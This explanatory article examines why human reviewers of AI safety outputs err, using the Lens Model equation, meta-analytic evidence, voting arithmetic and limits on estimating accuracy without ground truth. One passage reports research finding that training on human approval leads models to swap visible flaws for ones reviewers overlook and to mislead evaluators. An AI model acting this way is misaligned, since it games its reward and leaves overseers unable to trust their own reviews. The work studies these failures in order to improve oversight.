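# Telling missing knowledge from inconsistency in human reviewers of AI safety when no correct answers exist

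## What human reviewers of AI outputs judge and why they err

Human reviewers, also called raters, annotators, judges or evaluators in the literature, read what an AI system produces and judge whether it is safe. They make mistakes for different reasons. One reviewer may lack a fact that the screen did not show, another may have the fact but misread it, and a third may get wrong an answer they would have got right on a different day. Psychologists who study judgement can separate such causes with the Lens Model, which compares a person's judgements with the correct answers. Safety reviewers often judge outputs for which nobody has the correct answers, which makes the causes much harder to tell apart.

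### The review tasks

The simplest task is to choose between two labels, safe and unsafe. Even then, it can be unclear what the label covers. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety datasets give a single label to each pair of user prompt and AI response. A reviewer told to judge only the response may still react to an alarming prompt.

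Reviewers assigning severity scores judge how safe or unsafe a response is. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators with two to three years' experience of safety evaluation scored responses using a rubric that runs from 0 (completely unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The paper elsewhere describes the scale as running from 1 to 5, and the middle grade covers both "neutral" content and content with minor safety concerns, so two careful people could use the same number differently. In preference tasks, reviewers pick the better of two responses to the same prompt instead of using a scale.

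Reviews of code and of agent transcripts take longer because the reviewer has to follow a sequence of steps. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running programs or operating a phone. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two product-operations professionals judged phone-operating agents from the instruction, the interaction history, a screenshot, the safety protocol and the agent's output. They labelled incomplete, malformed or wrongly targeted actions separately, because failing at a dangerous task doesn't show that an agent would refuse it. How well reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators gave exactly matching answers 91.5% of the time on the risk of an agent's tool calls and 49.6% on its helpfulness.

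Developers train models on reviewers' labels, turn reviewers' preferences into the reward signal that steers training, and use both to evaluate finished models. Human labels also train and check the automated classifiers that do most of the reviewing. When annotators relabelled a set of prompts for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of the prompts switched between safe and harmful. A classifier trained on the new labels scored 0.811 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.800 for the old labels. The researchers deliberately picked borderline prompts, so the 27.5% is not an estimate for ordinary data. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the paper's authors checked an automated judge on 152 responses and relabelled as safe 11.33% of those it had marked unsafe. *Dialectics of Alignment* interprets this as a sign that the judge is stricter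 than people are, but this treats the human labels as the baseline, and the comparison doesn't test whether those labels are sound.

### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

The criterion is the correct answer against which a judgement would be scored. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that the criterion for a given item may be unknown or contested, and that the assumption of a single true answer may be mistaken. They add that a team with the true answer for every item would not need annotators. Having "no ground truth" is therefore normal in this work, but the phrase covers three situations that call for different treatment.

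The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, builds its research agenda on human supervision around outputs whose quality someone could in theory know but may not be able to discern immediately. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda assumes that a model produces such outputs, which may be text, code or actions, and that one or more people express preferences about them, with or without saying how confident they are. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than these people do. Other AI systems may help them, but those systems are also less expert than the model under review. Developers then use the human judgements to align the model, that is, to bring its behaviour into line with what people intend. AISI's example is a judge who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether or how it will run. The agenda attributes systematic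 human error to idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, though limited attention can also cause intermittent lapses, which are not systematic.

**The answer arrives late or is expensive to get.** A flaw in approved code may be discovered when an attacker exploits it a year later, though a thorough and expensive security audit could have found it at once. Waiting for the answer can also be dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the real test of an aligned model is whether it misbehaves after release, and that nobody can safely run this test on a model that could do serious harm. Researchers rely instead on proxies such as honesty evaluations, and have to judge how much these reveal about how the model will behave after release.

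**An answer exists only under a chosen policy or set of values.** Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule against "offensive language" that leaves open whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks it. Until somebody decides, a reviewer's judgment can't be right or wrong. Rewording the rule may not be neutral either, because each clarification favours somebody's values. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues go further in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, describing human values as latent, dependent on context, different between people and cultures, and changing over time.

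One item can combine these situations. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes a post that contains a reclaimed slur, where the right label depends on who wrote it. Someone could look up the author's identity, but reviewers who know it may still disagree about where hate speech begins, and no further fact about the post will settle that.

### Why approval does not show correctness

Bowkis and colleagues argue against using reviewers' approval as a substitute for an answer nobody can check on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it lacks the clear criteria for success that a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has. People may still judge fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. Bowkis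 and colleagues argue that deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety is such a task.

Their central point is that training a model on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers are flawed, and that reviewers reject 16 of these and approve the other 84 answers, 4 of which are flawed. Suppose training then repairs 8 of the 16 rejected answers, and in the other 8 replaces the visible flaw with one that reviewers overlook. Approval rises from 84% to 100%, but correctness rises only from 80% to 88%, and the flawed share of approved answers rises from under 5% to 12%.

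The claim has experimental support from tasks where researchers had correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) covers question answering and programming tasks whose correct answers a computer could determine. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method just described.) The researchers measured how often outputs were correct, how often people approved them, how often people judged wrongly, and how often people approved a wrong output. They report that RLHF made models better at convincing people without a matching gain in correctness. Nobody can run this comparison on hard-to-supervise tasks, so the claim there rests on argument. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily, but they worry about harder tasks to come.

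### Four causes of a wrong judgement

A cue is a feature of the output or its context that a reviewer can observe and use, such as the name of an encryption method in a line of code. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it perfectly reliable but always wrong. A reviewer can also be consistent but wrong, and so can a team, whose members may agree because they share a misunderstanding of the concept.

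Suppose a reviewer approves code for registering users on a website, but the code scrambles passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can defeat. This mistake could have happened in four ways.

- **Information limit.** The reviewer sees a call to a password-scrambling function, but the choice of method sits in a file that nobody showed them. The visible code is compatible with a safe method and with an unsafe one, and no amount of expertise would settle which it is.
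- **Knowledge limit.** "MD5" stands in plain view and the reviewer does not know that it is insecure. An expert with the same screen would have rejected the code.
- **Inconsistency.** The reviewer knows about MD5 and usually rejects it, but this time their eye slid past the line.
- **Use of a different standard.** The reviewer took the job to be a check of structure and readability, or assumed that a security team would look at the code later. By the standard they applied, approval was correct.

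The MD5 code comes from an experiment in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022). The 150 participants, most of them working developers, received 160 lines of Java with two planted vulnerabilities: the MD5 method, and an error message that wrote a user's unencrypted password to a log file. Two security engineers had found both flaws in the same code beforehand, so a lack of information cannot explain the misses. Of the 33 participants who received no special instructions, 7 (21%) found the MD5 flaw and one (3%) found the password in the log. Another 41 were told that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Of these, 25 (61%) found the MD5 flaw and 19 (46%) found the password. Both groups saw the same code, and random differences in skill cannot plausibly account for so wide a gap. The most likely explanation is a difference in the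 standard people applied and the attention that went with it.

The instructed participants who still missed a flaw are harder to classify. Each reviewed the code only once, so a gap in knowledge and a lapse look the same in the results. When the researchers asked for reasons, seven of the instructed participants mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience for MD5. For the password in the log, six said they had overlooked it and four said they lacked the knowledge. Oesterling and colleagues, drawing on psychological research, note that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision, so these answers are suggestive at best.

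In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 80 of 146 participants missed a planted vulnerability. After being told that the code contained one, but not what or where it was, 20 of them found it and 60 still did not. This suggests that the 20 had knowledge they had not been applying, and that many of the 60 may have lacked it. However, the warning came with a second reading, which might by itself have helped a few people whose first miss was a lapse. A group that reread the code without a warning would have shown how many.

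Safety annotators also sometimes apply a different standard from the one they were given. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes annotators who had to decide separately, for each category of harm, whether a conversation met the written definition. Some treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so when they labelled a conversation as financial harm, they did not also label it as non-violent crime. They may have understood the conversation fully and erred only in how they applied the categories.

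Existing schemes for sorting annotation problems divide them somewhat differently. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources. "Impossibility", where the data do not contain enough to determine the label, is close to an information limit. "Ambiguity" in the instructions and "subjectivity" both lead reviewers to apply different standards. "Identity" covers annotators from the wrong population, such as an AI system in a task meant to collect human preferences. "Error" is any failure to follow instructions, so it includes both the tired annotator, who may do better tomorrow, and the one who habitually labels by keyword instead of reading and will mislabel the same items again.

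### What the cause changes

The usual defence against individual mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority view. How well this works depends on why they err. Let nine reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right on every item, and let their errors be independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

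Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k reviewers are right. A majority vote makes nine mediocre reviewers as accurate as one good reviewer. Suppose instead that all nine are right on the same 70% of items and wrong on the same 30%, because the items they get wrong contain a flaw that none of them knows about. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but the majority is now right only 70% of the time, and ninety reviewers with the same gap in knowledge would do no better.

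Partial overlap in reviewers' errors is enough to remove most of the gain from majority voting. Suppose three-quarters of the items are straightforward and each reviewer gets 90% of them right, while the other quarter carry a misleading cue and each reviewer gets only 10% of them right. Average accuracy is again 70% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Even if lapses within each group are independent, the majority is right on almost all the straightforward items and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, so its accuracy is about 75%.

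Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine language models on how pairs of sentences relate logically, scoring their answers against the majority label from 100 human annotators. Individual models were right about 68% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would predict fewer than one. Human reviewers' errors may overlap less than models' do, but Bowkis and colleagues list shared human biases among the reasons why many favourable reviews can add up to less evidence than they seem to.

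A majority vote works best against lapses, because they are the errors most likely to be independent. It works less well when reviewers lack knowledge. A mixed panel may include someone who knows about MD5, but the majority can still overrule that person. Voting helps least when a file is missing, because everyone who lacks the file is misled. When reviewers apply different standards, the vote reflects the standard that most of the panel holds.

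A wrong diagnosis also harms the reviewers. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of managers who treated low agreement as proof of careless work. The managers rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and did not pay them, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or undecidable items.

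## The Lens Model equation: splitting accuracy when correct answers are known

When the correct answers are known, a researcher can calculate how much accuracy a reviewer loses to limited information, to poor knowledge and to inconsistency. The calculation grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose 1952 account of judgement starts from the fact that people usually can't observe the thing they want to judge, such as a stranger's intelligence or tomorrow's rain. They see cues, each imperfectly related to that thing, and combine them into a judgement much as a lens gathers scattered rays. The judgement is accurate to the extent that it relates to the cues in the same way the truth does.

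In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues expressed this picture statistically in two papers, one of them on how clinicians draw inferences. Ledyard Tucker replied in the same journal with a note that rewrote their result in the form researchers use today.

### Deriving the equation

The Lens Model equation starts from two regressions, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) set out in *Determinants of linear judgment*. In their notation, Y_e is the criterion (e for environment), Y_s is the reviewer's judgement (s for subject), and X_1 to X_k are the cues.

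Y_e = β_e,1·X_1 + … + β_e,k·X_k + ε_e

Y_s = β_s,1·X_1 + … + β_s,k·X_k + ε_s

The first regression finds the cue weights that best predict the correct answers, and the second finds those that best predict this reviewer's answers. Their predictions are Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s, respectively. The residuals ε_e and ε_s are the differences between the actual values and these predictions.

Now rescale Y_e and Y_s so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between them, which is the reviewer's achievement r_a, then equals their covariance, and the covariance splits into four parts:

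r_a = Cov(Ŷ_e, Ŷ_s) + Cov(Ŷ_e, ε_s) + Cov(ε_e, Ŷ_s) + Cov(ε_e, ε_s)

The two middle parts are zero because least-squares regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, and each prediction is a weighted sum of those cues. This is why both regressions must use the same cues.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. After the rescaling, the standard deviation of Ŷ_e equals R_e, the correlation between the criterion and its prediction, and the standard deviation of ε_e equals √(1−R_e²). The same holds on the reviewer's side with R_s. Substituting gives Tucker's equation:

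r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Environmental predictability, R_e, measures how well the cues predict the criterion under the best linear weighting, so a low value suggests an information limit. Knowledge match, G, is the correlation between the two predictions, Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s, and it falls when the reviewer's cue weights differ from those that best predict the criterion. Consistency, R_s, measures how closely the reviewer's judgements follow the linear rule that best fits those judgements. C is the correlation between the two residuals.

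The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of items, even if a straight-line rule describes the reviewer badly. The terms can still be misinterpreted. Karelaia and Hogarth call R_s "response consistency" in their text and "response linearity" in their diagram of the model. The second name is safer because a reviewer can depart from a straight line without being inconsistent.

### Two reviewers with the same accuracy

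In an invented example, reviewers rate the risk of pieces of code, and a later audit establishes how severe the flaws were. The reviewers see two uncorrelated cues, which are how much unchecked user input reaches the code and how many permissions the code requests. With everything on the same scale, the cues' weights in predicting the audit result are 0.64 and 0.48, which gives R_e = √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8. We also assume that C is zero.

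Reviewer A has roughly the right idea but gives unchecked input about five times the weight of permissions, when the proper ratio is four to three, so G = 0.9. A is also erratic, with R_s = 0.6. Reviewer B looks only at permissions, so G = 0.6, but does so consistently, with R_s = 0.9. Their achievement is identical because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432.

| | G | R_s | r_a | r_a with perfect consistency | r_a with perfect knowledge |
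|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.432 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Reviewer B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.432 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

A manager who knew only the two accuracy scores would have no reason to treat A and B differently. Yet a course on software security would help B a great deal and A hardly at all. A needs fewer items per hour, a checklist, or a second look. Neither can exceed 0.8 by following a linear rule, however well taught and rested, unless the screen shows more information.

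The equation cannot distinguish a reviewer who applies a different standard from one who lacks the relevant knowledge. Both put heavy weight on the wrong cues and have a low G, so someone has to ask them what they thought they were judging.

### What the residuals can hide

Suppose reviewer A's residuals do correlate with those of the criterion, at C = 0.25. The second term of the equation then adds 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12, and A's achievement rises from 0.432 to 0.552. In this case, some of the variation that looked like inconsistency made A more accurate.

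C may be positive because the analyst left out a cue that the reviewer used. For example, Reviewer A may have noticed that a comment in the code contradicts what the code does, and such contradictions may often accompany real flaws. C may also be positive because the correct answers and the reviewer's judgments depend on the cues in the same non-linear way. Karelaia and Hogarth name both possibilities. C can be negative if the reviewer reacts to the missing cue in the wrong direction, and with few items it can differ from zero by chance.

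A C of zero does not show that ε_s is random. If A marks down code with unusual indentation, and indentation has nothing to do with security, this habit ends up in ε_s and lowers R_s just as random lapses would. C stays at zero because the habit is unrelated to the truth. But the habit is stable, and rest or a slower pace would not remove it.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

The column for perfect consistency describes a rule that an organisation can build by regressing a reviewer's past ratings on the cues. The organisation then uses the rule's predicted ratings in place of the reviewer's own. Researchers call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. The rule always gives the same rating to the same cues, so R_s becomes 1, the reviewer's residual disappears, and achievement becomes G·R_e. The gain over the reviewer is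 G·R_e − r_a, which is 0.288 for reviewer A and 0.048 for reviewer B.

Bootstrapping copies what the reviewer believes, right or wrong. B's model would ignore unchecked input on every item, forever. It also throws away whatever the reviewer knew that the regression missed, so the trade is worth making only if

G·R_e·(1−R_s) > C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The model is more accurate than reviewer A as long as C is below 0.6, which is a very wide margin. For reviewer B the limit is about 0.18. Replacing a steady reviewer with the model therefore lowers accuracy if the reviewer has even a little insight that the model misses.

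Fitting such a model requires only cues and ratings. Testing whether the model is better than the person requires correct answers, and most of the evidence on this question comes from fields where correct answers exist.

### Five decades of evidence

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model studies published between 1954 and 2006. Their working paper covers 259 task environments from 78 papers. Each environment had an average of 19 people making 88 judgements each, and the total was almost 320,000 judgements. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers. The means given here come from the working paper.

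Mean achievement was 0.55. G averaged 0.81, R_e 0.79, R_s 0.80 and C only 0.05. Reviewers of everything from X-rays to loan applications thus lost roughly equal amounts of accuracy to each of the three causes. Across environments, however, achievement correlated most strongly with G (0.77), then with R_s (0.52) and R_e (0.40). G and R_s were also correlated with each other (0.42). People who know what matters tend to apply that knowledge consistently, so pairs as lopsided as A and B may be uncommon.

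Models of judges had a mean validity of 0.64, a gain of 0.09 over the judges themselves. The gain was positive in every category of task and person that the working paper tabulates, but it was 0.11 for novices and only 0.01 for experts. Experts also had a mean C of 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, which fits the idea that experts knew things the regressions left out. An AI developer that employs specialists as reviewers should expect a gain nearer to the experts' figure. Karelaia and Hogarth add that only a test on new items can establish a model's validity, but their figures come from the items that researchers used to fit the models.

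The number of cues matters for safety work because a page of AI output has many more than three. Mean G was 0.88 in studies with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more, which included every field study in the collection.

The learning studies compared outcome feedback (the correct answer after each judgement), cognitive feedback (how people have been weighting the cues) and task information (how the cues actually relate to the criterion). After Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for starting levels, only task information reliably improved the product G·R_s, by 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the regression. The raw improvements were larger (0.35 with task information, 0.28 with no feedback), but the groups with task information had started lower and had more room to improve. The corresponding regressions for achievement itself showed no significant effect of any kind of feedback.

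Without correct answers, we can't tell safety reviewers how the cues relate to real harm, because the weights β_e that describe this relationship come from a regression on the correct answers. That leaves cognitive feedback, for which the meta-analysis found no evidence of a benefit.

### Correcting for measurement error

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argued that earlier averages were too low because study designs had weakened the correlations. They used 31 studies with 49 judgement tasks, excluding any in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, reasoning that working professionals seldom get either. They then corrected for small samples, for unreliable measurement of judgements and criteria, and for studies that had cut a continuous scale into two categories.

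For unreliable measurement and restricted range, the correction of G starts from this relation:

G_observed = S × √(rel_s × rel_e) × G_true

Here rel_s and rel_e are the reliabilities of the judgements and of the criterion, and S corrects for the sample of cases being more or less varied than the population. If the judgements have a reliability of 0.73 (the average that Kaufmann and colleagues used for medical studies that reported none), the criterion is perfectly reliable and S = 1, then an observed G of 0.60 implies a true value of 0.60/√0.73, or about 0.70.

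| | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, sampling error only | Kaufmann and colleagues, all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge match, G | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Model of the judge, G·R_e | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Much of the difference between the first two columns probably comes from leaving out the learning studies. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean achievement of 0.44 and a bootstrapping gain of 0.07 in the environments where people had no chance to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues also found a gain of 0.07 before the further corrections.

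The reported gain after the corrections is 0.23, which would make bootstrapping far more attractive. That figure is hard to accept because it is the model's corrected validity (0.62) minus the person's uncorrected achievement (0.39). Using the person's corrected achievement (0.45) gives a gain of 0.17. The size of the correction also rests partly on an assumption, because no reliabilities were available for judges in education, psychology and several other fields, and the analysis used 0.90 for all of them.

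Dividing G by the reviewer's reliability can also make it harder to tell inconsistency from lack of knowledge. Random error in a reviewer's ratings does not push the regression weights in any particular direction, so over many items it lowers R_s but leaves G unchanged. The division then overstates the reviewer's knowledge by correcting for noise that R_s already reflects. With few items, noise in the weights also lowers G, so some correction is reasonable, though not necessarily this one. The uncorrected figures are also the ones that describe reviewers' everyday performance, including lapses.

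The two meta-analyses' findings on expertise are in the same direction. In the 2013 data, before the full corrections, experts had a higher R_s than students (0.83 against 0.71) but a lower G (0.57 against 0.69), and their achievement was about the same. This is weak evidence that experts know less, because the groups mostly did different tasks and only one of the studies compared them directly.

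*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a later analysis by the same group, found that models of judges did better against objective criteria than against subjective ones or test scores. In safety review, the "correct answer" is often the opinion of a more senior person, which is a subjective criterion.

### Splitting information and consistency further

R_e and R_s each cover more than one kind of failure. *Seven Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) extends the equation for forecasters, and its components correspond closely to what happens during a review.

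They split predictability into how far the complete facts determine the outcome and how faithfully the information system conveys those facts. They split consistency into the reliability of acquiring information and the reliability of processing it. Leaving out the residual terms, and in simplified notation, the correlation becomes a product of five factors:

r_a = R_full × F × G × V × P

R_full measures how well the complete facts predict the criterion, and F measures how faithfully the material shown to the reviewer conveys those facts. V measures how reliably the reviewer picks up the cues, and P measures how reliably they turn those cues into a rating. Reviewer A's R_e of 0.8 might be the product of R_full = 0.95 and F = 0.84, and their R_s of 0.6 might be the product of V = 0.75 and P = 0.8.

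In the MD5 password example from the previous section, a missing file is a loss of fidelity. A reviewer who has the file but overlooks the line has failed to acquire the cue. A reviewer who sees the line but treats it as serious one day and trivial another has a processing problem. The remedies are, respectively, to show the file, highlight the line, and write down how much the finding should count. The plain Lens Model would group the last two problems together as a low R_s.

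The remaining two of the seven components deal with something that a correlation cannot detect at all. If a reviewer rates every output 20 points safer than it is, r_a does not change. Stewart and Lusk therefore worked with the Brier skill score, which compares the squared error of probability forecasts with the error from always stating the base rate. In a standard decomposition, with f for the forecasts, o for the outcomes and s for a standard deviation,

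skill = r_a² − (r_a − s_f/s_o)² − ((mean f − mean o)/s_o)²

The second term is conditional bias, a penalty for forecasts that vary too much or too little for their accuracy. The third is unconditional bias, a penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe, so s_o = 0.3. A reviewer with r_a = 0.432 states probabilities with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 0.3. The reviewer's skill is 0.19 − 0.32 − 0.25, or about −0.39, which is worse than writing "10%" on every item. With the same r_a and neither bias, skill would be 0.19.

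### Language models as judges

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) applied the equation to language models instead of human judges. The models were asked whether short German chat messages came from a human or an AI. The source of all 300 messages was known, with 61 written by students and 239 by two language models. The cues were 34 measurable properties of the text, such as word length, readability and the share of adjectives.

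The cues predicted authorship moderately well, with R_e = 0.56, or 0.40 on messages not used for fitting. G was strongly negative, between −0.49 and −0.61, for most of the models that developers had trained further to act as assistants. These models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI authorship, though the pattern in these messages was mostly the reverse. Laubrock suggests, but could not test, that the models had learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as stiff and formal. After its first stage of further training, OLMo 2 weighted the same properties the other way and had a G of 0.37.

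When G is negative, greater consistency lowers a judge's achievement instead of raising it. With R_e = 0.4 and G = −0.6, a judge whose R_s is 0.5 has an achievement of −0.12, and making that judge perfectly consistent lowers it to −0.24. Human reviewers can have a negative G if they share a confident but backward idea of what danger looks like.

In a second task, the models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Fifteen cues again gave R_e = 0.56, and the models' G ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. After the further training, every model treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail barely correlated with the truth (0.03). They also ignored the use of "I" and "my", the most valid single cue.

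Laubrock trained simple classifiers on language models' internal states and found that the classifiers separated genuine from fake hotel reviews well, while the models' own answers stayed near chance. The models had taken in information that they didn't use in their answers. Researchers can't inspect a human reviewer's internal states this way. They have only the reviewer's judgements, so they would have to infer from a low G that the reviewer had information and didn't use it.

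### Where the equation misleads

**Linearity.** Some features are dangerous only in combination. Suppose a script is harmful exactly when it both reads private files and has network access, and each feature appears independently in half of all scripts. A reviewer who applies this rule perfectly has an achievement of 1. But the best linear rule over the two features has a correlation of only 0.82 with both the truth and the reviewer's answers. R_s is therefore 0.82 even though the reviewer is perfectly consistent. The equation makes up the difference through C, which equals 1, and a linear model of the reviewer would achieve only 0.82. Someone who had the ratings but not the correct answers could not compute C, and might well mistake an R_s of 0.82 for inconsistency and send the reviewer for retraining.

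People also swap one cue for another. A reviewer might recognise an unsafe library from the import line in one file and from a function name in the next. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a single set of weights per person can't represent this. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* objects that the regression approach shifted attention from the process of adjusting between cues to its outcome, and proposes a model of that process.

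All the terms depend on which cues the analyst lists. Suppose the analyst in the first example adds a third cue, the age of the code's libraries, which raises R_e from 0.8 to 0.95, and suppose reviewer A has been ignoring it. A's ratings and r_a stay the same, but G drops from 0.9 to 0.76. Error that the first analysis attributed to missing information now counts as missing knowledge. This is right if the library versions were on the screen all along, but if A never saw them, the second analysis mistakes missing information for missing knowledge.

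A list of cues can miss much of the information in a text. In Laubrock's tests on the hotel reviews, a classifier using word frequencies separated genuine from fake reviews with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.44, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 with the truth under the usual assumption of normal distributions. The 15 hand-picked cues reached only 0.56, which therefore understates how much information the text contains. The problem is larger when people have to find the cues themselves, as reviewers of free text and code always do. In the working paper, mean C was 0.13 in studies of this kind, compared with 0.03 in studies where researchers supplied the cue values.

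Correlated cues cause a different problem because they can hide a reviewer's ignorance. If only the first of two cues matters but a reviewer relies entirely on the second, G will still be 0.9 when the two cues correlate at 0.9. The ignorance shows only when the cues disagree, and someone trying to slip harmful code past a review has good reason to make them disagree.

When a reviewer judges few items, regression finds patterns in noise. If the reviewer answers at random, the expected value of R_s² is k/(n−1) for k cues and n items. With 10 cues and 30 items this is 0.34, which gives an R_s of about 0.59, practically the same as reviewer A's. With 300 items, R_s falls to about 0.18. A quarter of the environments in the working paper had 25 or fewer judgements per person. Testing the fitted weights on items not used in the fitting, as Laubrock did, reveals the inflation, but it requires enough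 items to set some aside.

**Yes-or-no labels.** A reviewer may weigh the cues on a continuous scale but report only "safe" or "unsafe". A linear model can't fit these labels perfectly, even if the reviewer's rule is exactly linear and they apply it without error. When the underlying scores follow a normal distribution, R_s cannot exceed 0.80 if the reviewer calls half of the items unsafe, or 0.58 if they call 10% unsafe. A difference in R_s between a lenient and a strict reviewer would then mostly reflect their difference in strictness. Logistic regression suits such labels better, but Tucker's identity no longer holds exactly. A simpler remedy is to collect graded answers. Laubrock used the models' relative probabilities for the two answers instead of the answers themselves, and human reviewers could rate severity or state their confidence.

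Karelaia and Hogarth note that correlations implicitly penalise errors by their square and treat overestimates and underestimates alike. Even when answers are graded, a reviewer who underrates a few dangerous outputs can therefore have the same r_a as one who overrates a few harmless ones, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would not consider the two reviewers equally good.

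## What can still be estimated when correct answers are missing

Without the audit, an analyst studying reviewers A and B would have only their ratings and the cues, but regressing the ratings on the cues would still give each reviewer's cue weights and R_s. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) calls this the single system case, because it describes one person's judgement without reference to the environment or to anyone else. In a 1978 study described in the paper, 42 university faculty members assigned salaries to profiles of colleagues that did not state gender. Nobody could look up a correct salary, but the researchers, Roose and Doherty, could still fit a rule to each judge, apply the rules to 349 real colleagues and compare the results with what the university paid. They found a modest sex bias in the real salaries.

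Every other term in the Lens Model equation requires the criterion. R_e and G use the criterion as predicted from the cues, C uses the residual from that prediction, and r_a uses the criterion itself. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore excluded studies without criterion data from their meta-analysis, so its averages come entirely from tasks with known answers.

If C is zero, achievement (r_a) can't exceed R_s, because neither G nor R_e can exceed 1. Reviewer A's achievement could then be at most 0.6. But nobody can check that C is zero without the criterion, and when it isn't, achievement can exceed R_s. The reviewer who perfectly spotted scripts that both read private files and had network access had an R_s of 0.82 and an achievement of 1.

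### Reversing every answer

For yes-or-no labels, a short proof shows that no analysis of the labels and cues can recover accuracy. Let t_i be 1 if item i is truly unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let y_i be the reviewer's label. Over n items, accuracy is

a = (number of items with y_i = t_i) / n

Because there are only two labels, replacing every true answer t_i with 1 − t_i makes the reviewer right on exactly the items they previously got wrong, so their accuracy changes from a to 1 − a. The reviewer's labels and the cues stay the same, so any formula that uses only these gives the same result. If it gives 0.8 for a reviewer whose accuracy is 0.8, it would also give 0.8 for one whose accuracy is 0.2.

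Adding items or reviewers doesn't help to tell from agreement alone whether reviewers are mostly right or mostly wrong, because reversing all the correct answers would change every reviewer's accuracy from a to 1 − a and leave their agreement with each other unchanged.

Reversing a graded criterion changes the signs of r_a, G and C but leaves R_e as it was. A different case shows that R_e is also out of reach. Suppose the truth depends on nothing that the reviewers can see, perhaps because all the serious flaws are in files that nobody showed them. R_e is then zero, and G has no value because the best prediction from the cues is the same for every item. Reviewer A could have produced the same ratings in all three cases:

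| | R_s | R_e | G | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth as in the original example | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
| Every answer reversed | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.432 |
| Truth unrelated to anything visible | 0.6 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The reversed case seems absurd here only because we know from experience with code, not from the ratings, that unchecked input makes code less safe. In less familiar areas, a reversal can happen, as it did with the language models whose G was negative.

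Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, works out which results can be ruled out by logic from a reviewer's labels alone. When one reviewer sorts ten items into two classes, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items truly belong to each class and how many of each the reviewer gets right. Once we know that the reviewer put four items in one class and six in the other, only 35 remain (5 × 7), because anywhere from none to all of the four may be correct, and likewise for the six. These still include a perfect score and a score of zero.

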